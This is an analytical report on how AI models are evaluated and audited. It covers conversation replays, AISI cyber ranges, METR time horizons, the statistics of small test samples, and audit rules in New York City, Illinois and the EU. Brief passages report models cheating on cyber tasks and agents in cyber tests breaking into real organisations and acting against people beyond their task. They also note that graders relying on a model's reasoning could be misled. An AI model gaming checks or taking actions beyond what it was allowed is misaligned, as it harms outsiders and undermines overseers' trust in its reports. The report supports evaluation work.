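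The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so a replay tests only one step of the new model's behaviour. For example, a new model that gradually encourages a user's delusions over 20 messages may still reply sensibly when it takes over a conversation in which the old model has been sensible throughout. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they describe these experiments as preliminary. An average over ordinary chats might also not reveal a problem that develops only in a few long ones.

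The study left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts, API requests and conversations with attached files. People may prefer a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, which could make the forecasts for topics such as self-harm too low or too high, an error that collecting more of the permitted conversations would not correct.

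### When a misbehaviour never appears

If a misbehaviour has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). Setting this chance to 5% gives np = ln 20 = 3.0, so the upper bound on the rate, with 95% confidence, is

p = 3 / n

For 1.3 million conversations, the bound is about 2.3 per million, so a service that answered 100 million messages a day could stay within it and still produce 230 bad replies daily.

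Even this bound is too low for any one model, because the 1.3 million conversations came from four models. The bound is 4.3 per million for GPT-5.4, which had 700,000 conversations, and 15 per million for a model with 200,000. If the grader recognises only half of the bad replies, these bounds double.

The bound for unknown misbehaviours is weaker still. Before examining GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team assumed that its audit would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, it calculated that the audit could rule out only rates above about 29 per million. The audit found no new misbehaviours, but the conclusion depends on the team's assumption, and one known case of calculator hacking isn't enough to establish it.

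A developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for their true frequency. This helps only if someone can tell which conversations are risky. OpenAI continues to use adversarial tests, including targeted tests of severe capabilities, to look for rare but catastrophic failures.

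### A developer that grades its own forecasts

OpenAI selects the conversations, builds the simulation and runs the grader, and outsiders can't check the private data. If the forecast matches the rate measured after release, that shows the simulation was realistic, but not that the grader was right. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast may exactly match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high. A replay also detects only the misbehaviours that the grader or the audit looks for, so it could have warned OpenAI about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 only if sycophancy had been one of them.

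The public registration provides some protection because readers can see that the forecasts changed and how much the results depended on those changes. Williams and colleagues also corrected a transcription error that had made their method look better than it was. These are good signs of openness, but they don't replace an independent check.

OpenAI also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that changes to the simulation made it infeasible to compare them fairly with the model's real rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 and predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It judged that this increase did not materially change the model's risk. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have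 changed.

The GPT-6 Astra card reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the graders relied on the models' reasoning, some of that difference could come from Astra revealing less of its reasoning. An outside evaluator with access to a sample of the replies could grade them by the agent's actions alone and see whether the difference remained.

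## Risk testbeds run on successive frontier models

Few people ask ChatGPT to break into a company's network, so replaying ordinary conversations shows little about whether a model could do it. To find out, evaluators need a risk testbed, in this case a simulated network that each new model tries to attack.

### How to build a testbed

Designing a risk testbed begins with a specific harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute maps the ways a model's abilities could lead to a harm such as an attack on critical infrastructure. This map determines what the tasks must contain. If the danger comes from inexperienced attackers, the prompts should resemble what such people would write. The tasks also have to cover every step leading to the harm. AISI found that a model's performance can vary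 widely across areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common kinds of assessment. A relative assessment compares the new model, usually on benchmarks, with an older one that developers already consider safe. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts believe attackers lack. A threat simulation covers much of an end-to-end attack, so it doesn't depend on whether experts identified the right skill.

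Before testing, the evaluators decide how to score the tasks and which results should lead to action. AISI wants to define in advance which results would put a model above each threshold. Otherwise, a developer under commercial pressure could change the limit after seeing the score. People also need to check the scoring, because a model may find a way to pass without doing the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI examined five models for cheating on cyber tasks and caught all five.

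The testbed must include tasks that current models cannot do. Once most new models score close to full marks, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Evaluators should also record the version of every part of the testbed, including the tasks, scoring code, agent software and token limit. They should keep some tasks unseen until scoring. AISI, for example, searches for the prompts and tools that get the best performance from a model on one set of tasks, then scores the model on another.

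AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers of testing. The first was automated tests that took a few days to run. A surprising or worrying result led to one to two weeks of manual work by evaluators, and a large jump in ability could lead to several weeks of testing by experts. The triggers for a new test included a major update, a new tool linked to the model, and outside advances such as better agent software. Like the low-cost API tests, this design depends on the first stage detecting the change, and AISI called it an open question how often the lighter tests would miss a dangerous ability.

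### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a small company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones and that the model gets credit for each one it reaches.

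AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Without partial credit, Opus 4.6 and every earlier model would have scored zero, and AISI could not have seen how close models were getting.

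Partial credit is a poor measure of ability when a model gets stuck early. AISI had a second range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems and failed to complete it, so the result provides little evidence about the model's ability to attack the equipment.

The number of steps also depends on how many tokens a model may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The scores are therefore lower bounds, and evaluators can compare two models fairly only at the same limit.

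The range was also easier than many real targets because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How much ten attempts can show

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had half as many successes, but chance could easily explain the difference.

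Fisher's exact test shows how easily. The two checkpoints had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally able, any 9 of the 20 attempts could have been the successful ones, and the probability that exactly k of them belonged to the older checkpoint is

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 3, this is 120 × 210 / 167,960 = 0.15. Adding the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as 3 to 6, in either direction, gives p = 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

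The older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts, so the newer one would have needed 9 out of 10 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts each would have only about a 12% chance of producing a significant difference. By the standard calculation, AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence, since the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed it before. If the older checkpoint had failed in ten attempts, that difference alone would give p = 0.21. AISI remarks that a later version of the same model can change its estimates, which is plausible, but these counts don't establish it.

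Ten attempts are enough to detect larger differences between models. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones in ten attempts, while the newer checkpoint completed it six times (p = 0.01). But a testbed used this way is a poor tool for checking whether a small update has made a model more dangerous.

### A harder network

Mythos Preview's success left little room for The Last Ones to measure better models. AISI then built a series of harder ranges and spent five months on one called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a research company with much stronger security, and AISI did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

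On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved Zero Energy. The table combines run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with median times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time |
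|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |

The success rate went from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of q succeeds in all of 12 runs with probability q¹², which is 5% when q = 0.78, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably at least 78%. The success rate can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, but the median times suggest it is. Evaluators can therefore still get some information from a saturated range if they record time and cost.

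The result needs several qualifications. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what they could do, rather than what the public versions would do. The network had automated defences but no security team to respond to an attack. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start, although the models had no login details.

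AISI plans to correct the error and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The corrected range will be a different test, so even if the next model solves it in only half of its runs, AISI would have to run the Astra models on it too before anyone could conclude that models have become less able.

### Revising METR's tasks

METR has had to deal with this problem in its time-horizon estimates. Its model of success is

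p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and p is the chance that the AI model completes it. METR fits β and h to the model's results. The slope β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because when t = h the exponent is zero and p is one half.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15, and changed the definition or the human time estimate of 53 others. Some of the old tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on, or wrongly scored. METR also moved to different software for running the tests.

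Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes. METR had also run the model on the old tasks with the new software, which gave 270 minutes. By the method used earlier to split a change in risk, the change in software lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the change in tasks raised it by 50, although both figures include random variation between runs.

METR's March 2026 correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. It removed a penalty on large values of β that had made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon was overestimated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data as of October, lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours (294 minutes). After a new suite and a corrected formula, the estimate was close to its original value.

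### Running old models on the new test

Evaluators can connect an old series of results with a new one by running some of the old models on the new test, which is called anchoring. Without it, a change in the test can be mistaken for a change in the models. For example, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes on its old suite and 214 minutes on its new one.

| Comparison | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Apparent growth |
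|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the old suite | 138 min | 289 min | 2.1 times |
| Both on the new suite | 214 min | 320 min | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5 on the old, Opus 4.5 on the new | 138 min | 320 min | 2.3 times |

Comparing scores from different suites exaggerates the progress. The two proper comparisons, each within one suite, also disagree, because the new suite contains a somewhat different mix of tasks. Anchoring removes the error of mixing suites, but it doesn't show which suite is the better measure.

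The new suite lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimates for recent models, so METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Part of this apparent acceleration came from changing the test, although the two estimates also covered somewhat different sets of models.

METR used only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before as anchors. Some were no longer available, some would have needed different software to use the tools, and others had been too weak on release to affect the trend. Providers also retired three of the four models in Facchini's repeat audit. An evaluator can avoid this problem by including an open-weight model among the anchors and keeping a copy.

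### The ceiling of the suite

The enlarged suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. It notes that none takes more than 30 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its limit lies, so the fitted horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

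Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the results were now strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

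On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

AISI has a similar problem with a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, of which only six take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To get a usable estimate, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps success rates below 100% often enough to fit a curve and allows comparison of models from different years. The estimate understates what recent models can do with more tokens, so it is more useful for studying trends than for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

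Longer tasks can measure more capable models, but they take longer to run and score. METR runs each task six times, then uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating, and a complete evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Although the tracker is meant to run all year, it had no new entry between 8 May and early October, and METR says it can't promise to cover every important release.

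Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Such tasks leave more room for improvement, but people have to judge the answers, and reviewers may disagree about what is useful.

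### Unseen tasks and fresh inputs

A model may do well on a task because its training data contained the answer. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so METR checked its results without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

This looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove memorisation. Nearly all of the difference came from the public RE-Bench tasks, which ask the model to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this kind. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If the suite had contained private tasks of the same kind and difficulty, METR could have tested that explanation directly.

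Evaluators can write new tasks from material that did not exist when the developer trained the model, instead of hiding existing tasks. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, May 2026) uses current headlines and summaries from the BBC and Reuters to test whether a model presents the same event differently to different people. Each prompt names one of 42 identities, such as a student or a Catholic, and asks one of seven questions, such as how the news affects that person. Each article produces 294 prompts per model. The pilot covered 23 models and had 12 monitoring runs over four batches of news.

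Because answers vary by chance, the method includes a correction when repeated answers are available. Let D be the average distance between answers to different identities, and N the average distance between repeated answers to the same identity. The score is

S = max(0, D − N)

A score above zero is weak evidence of a difference on its own. The formula replaces negative values with zero, so even a model that treats everyone alike will average slightly above zero by chance. The main study also bases its distances on the words in each answer, so two answers with the same meaning can count as far apart. Some differences are also reasonable, because a new pension rule, for example, affects a student and a retired person differently. Haque and colleagues therefore use high scores to select cases for people to read, and set no threshold for harm.

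Fresh inputs make scores harder to compare over time, because the test changes with the news. If a model's score rises from one batch to the next, either the model changed or the new stories divide people more. Haque and colleagues give every model the same articles, which makes the models comparable within a batch. To follow one model over time, evaluators would also need a fixed anchor, such as an open-weight model that they run themselves on every batch. A change in the anchor's score would show the effect of the news, though the same news might affect another model's score somewhat differently.

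Each released batch includes the collection date, the prompts, the list of identities, the scoring code and when the team accessed the models. Other researchers can rerun an old batch, but newer models may have been trained on it.

### Growth between annual tests

METR's results since late 2024 suggest that the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it doubles three times between two annual tests, an eightfold increase. In general, an ability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months.

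The table assumes this rate and that a model crosses a danger threshold at a random time, so on average half the interval passes before the next test.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Growth past the threshold after the average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.0 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

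The same formula gives how long a suite will last. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 5.3 hours. Reaching 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement, takes log₂(16 / 5.3) = 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. METR posted its warning about the 16-hour limit less than six months after the model's release. To last a year at this pace, a suite needs tasks at least eight times as long as the current horizon, and some longer still to show where models fail.

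Planning this far ahead is difficult because the estimated pace keeps changing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks doubled every eight months, which implies growth of 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of 5.9 times a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI said that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts even though it kept raising them. After Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reported.

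Eightfold growth in task length doesn't mean eight times the danger, and the same proportional growth can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

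Growth may also be slower outside a testbed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks models complete reliably grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The argument is based on OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of AI. METR's older tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work is often vague. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. This is a good reason not to apply the eightfold figure to office work in general. The difference matters less for breaking into a network, because an attacker can easily tell whether the attempt has succeeded.

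The right testing interval therefore depends on the property being tested. The preference for founders from elite universities in Facchini's audits persisted for a year, and an annual test was enough to confirm it. An annual test of cyber ability in early 2026 would have found that no publicly released model could complete The Last Ones, and that would have remained the official result while two models solved a much harder network.

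### When agents leave the test

Realistic cyber tests give AI agents attack tools and sometimes an internet connection. In the summer of 2026, several such tests harmed outsiders. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July.

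In a small number of AISI's own evaluation runs, agents used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given them this access because real attackers have it, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test design.

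These pauses are a drawback of realistic testing, in addition to the harm to the people and organisations involved. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 40% during a two-month pause, and evaluators learn nothing about it during the pause unless they have a safer test to use instead.

The safeguards also make the tests less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, so the models could not look up documentation or download tools as an attacker would. Working offline makes an accident less likely, but a model that fails offline might succeed with a connection. The restriction makes little difference to the conclusion about a model that solves the range anyway, as both Astra models did.

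## Annual audits in law and audits that lapse when the system changes

Laws that require testing differ in how long a result stays valid. New York City and Illinois require an audit every year. The European Union requires a new assessment after a substantial change to a high-risk system, but sets no yearly deadline. The table compares the three rules, with hiring tools as the example for the EU.

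| | New York City | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | For hiring tools, the provider itself |
| What they examine | Selection rates by sex and race | A developer's compliance with its safety duties | The system's compliance with the AI Act |
| How long the result counts | One year | Until the next yearly audit | Until a substantial modification |
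| New examination after a mid-year change | No | No, but a public report on a new model | Yes, if the change is substantial |

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Under section 20-871 of the city's code, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

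The rule applies only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview doesn't need an audit.

The auditor needs no licence, but must be able to judge impartially. The rule excludes anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also excludes anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or has a financial interest in either.

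The main calculation is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the department's example, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

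The rule sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.58 for white candidates. The employer would meet the audit requirement by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws might still forbid the tool.

Small groups make some ratios very unstable. In the first example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain the omission and publish the group's numbers.

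### An update between two audits

The rule does not require a new audit after an update. If a vendor replaces the language model behind a screening tool three months after the audit, the employer can apparently rely on the old result for nine more months. A lawyer could argue that the update created a new, unaudited tool, but the rule does not define when an update does that. Facchini's proposal to repeat the audit whenever the model changes would remove the doubt.

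Even the next audit might not reveal the problem. It must normally use records of the tool's real decisions, and the rule limits the age of the audit but not of those records. In one of the department's examples, an employer supplies three years of data. Suppose the old model had a ratio of 0.90 for some group and the new one has 0.70. An audit that pooled three years of decisions, nine months of them by the new model, would report about 0.85, assuming that applicants arrive at a steady rate and the most selected group's rate stays the same. An auditor could avoid this by reporting each version separately, which the rule allows but does not require.

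### Official evidence on compliance

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

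These figures don't give a compliance rate. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that had identified them as having published audits, so the sample excluded employers that had never commissioned one. The 17 problems were only potential violations, and several could concern the same company. They included poor methods, doubts about the auditor's independence and faults in publication, so a company could have a recent audit that was still inadequate.

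The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

Timko and Schmidt also report that the department did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits or identify when the audits were done. Checking a date is much easier than deciding whether a model has changed significantly, so a law with more complicated triggers would need considerably better enforcement.

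The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the yearly requirement. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the violations the Comptroller had identified.

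### Illinois and the large developers

Illinois's SB 315 applies to companies rather than individual tools. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Unlike similar laws in California and New York, it requires an independent audit every year. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

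The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers of frontier models, defined as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement applies to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

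The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as serious incidents that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover matters such as danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

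The law therefore doesn't require the auditor to test a model. An auditor might find that a developer fully followed its framework even if the framework's tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. The auditor does have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

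A new or substantially modified model does not trigger another audit. Instead, by the time the developer releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

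If a developer completes an audit in January 2028 and releases a new model in February, the public would get the developer's own account of the risks in February, but an auditor might not check it until January 2029. By then the model may already have a successor. The delayed audit would still be useful, because the auditor could find out whether the company really carried out the assessments it described.

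The developer also has considerable influence over the trigger, because its framework must describe how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" and the law does not define the term. A new safety filter or a lower default reasoning effort might not count, although earlier cases show that such changes can alter a product's behaviour.

A developer that fails to get the audit or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty. The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue. These are small sums for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so the published report may be a stronger incentive to comply.

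It is unclear whether there will be enough qualified auditors. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, is quoted in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* as saying that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, writes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The forum's members have an interest in avoiding strict requirements, but the two claims also concern different skills. An accounting firm may be good at checking whether a company followed its procedures but have no one who could judge a test for biological weapons. Lawmakers delayed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives the market another year to grow.

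### The EU's rule on substantial modifications

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. Under *Article 43*, the provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. *Recital 128* describes such a modification as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose.

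Systems that keep learning in use are a partial exception. Changes to them don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could plan to retrain it every month on new applications and set limits for its accuracy and its treatment of different groups. Retraining within that plan would not require a new assessment, but switching to another company's language model probably would.

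Under the Act's rules on post-market monitoring, the provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its use. A change to the system requires a new assessment, while monitoring can also detect a decline in performance that has another cause, such as a different group of applicants.

Both duties are hard to meet for a company whose product depends on a served model. For example, a company that used GPT-4.1 in a hiring tool would have known of the change that Facchini found only if its own monitoring had detected it.

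Europe has no experience yet with the reassessment rule, because lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Hiring tools are usually stand-alone systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists a grace period for the monitoring rules as well.

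### A certificate based on live measurements

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, goes further and proposes making certification itself continuous. The organisation first identifies the risks of its machine-learning system, turns them into quality requirements and sets up the monitoring. Software then automatically measures the system and compares the results with the requirements.

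A model that looks for tumours in medical scans can illustrate how a requirement becomes a metric (the example is not Fraunhofer's). One risk is that the model works badly on some makes of scanner. The requirement might be that it finds at least 90% of tumours on every make. The metric would be the share of confirmed tumours that the model found in the latest 200 cases from each make. Someone also has to decide what counts as confirmed and how old a case may be.

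The evidence comes from every stage of the system's life and includes the datasets, the model's structure and parameters, its test results, and measures of robustness. Monitoring tools convert the evidence into a standard format and make it available to an external auditor through an API. The auditor assesses it and reports to a governing authority, which issues or revokes the certificate.

Assessment is continuous, so the method doesn't depend on anyone declaring a "substantial modification". If an unannounced update makes the model worse at finding tumours, the metric falls whether or not the provider knows the cause. But the authority still needs a rule for responding to low scores. A model that finds 92% of tumours would, by chance, score below 90% in about one in eight samples of 200 tumours. If the authority revoked certificates after a single low score, many good systems would lose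 theirs. A sequential test such as Podkopaev and Ramdas's would allow frequent checks while keeping the risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit.

Fraunhofer FOKUS claims that the method eliminates the gaps between traditional audits, which it says take place every six to twelve months. This can be true only for properties that someone has turned into a metric and can measure promptly. The method would not have covered GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, because OpenAI had no test for it. For a diagnostic model, confirmed diagnoses can take months to arrive, and until then the auditor would be judging the model on old cases.

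### Three speeds of auditing

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader system for the leading AI companies. Auditors with deep access to confidential information would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction.

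The proposal matches the pace of auditing to how quickly each part of a company changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. A major event, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would continuously track whatever can change overnight, including API behaviour and system configuration.

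Each finding would come with validity conditions, the assumptions that must stay true for anyone to rely on it. If an important one failed, the finding would lapse automatically. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, provided its weights, system prompt and safety filter stay the same. If the company replaced the filter, this finding would lapse but a finding about who can stop a release would not, so the auditor would have to repeat only part of the work.

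Conditions of this kind depend on the company reporting its changes. The shift in Claude Fable 5.1 would not have triggered a condition based on version labels, so an auditor can add a condition based on behaviour, such as a daily low-cost test of the model's outputs.

If a finding lapsed whenever the system changed, how long it lasted would depend on the endpoint. Assuming changes arrive at random at the average rate in Chauvin and colleagues' logprob study, 0.86 a year, a finding has a 42% chance of still holding after a full year (e^−0.86). At the rate for the provider Fireworks, the chance is 11%. Findings about some closed models might last longer, because most of the suspected changes were in open-weight models.

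A lapsed finding, such as Facchini's on founders from elite universities, may still be correct. If every harmless change made findings lapse, companies would pay for many audits that confirmed the old result, and might become reluctant to install useful updates. If too few changes did, findings would remain in force after the system they described had been replaced. Auditors have little evidence so far on which changes should make a finding lapse.

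### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state how much confidence it deserves, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Basis of the conclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
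| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

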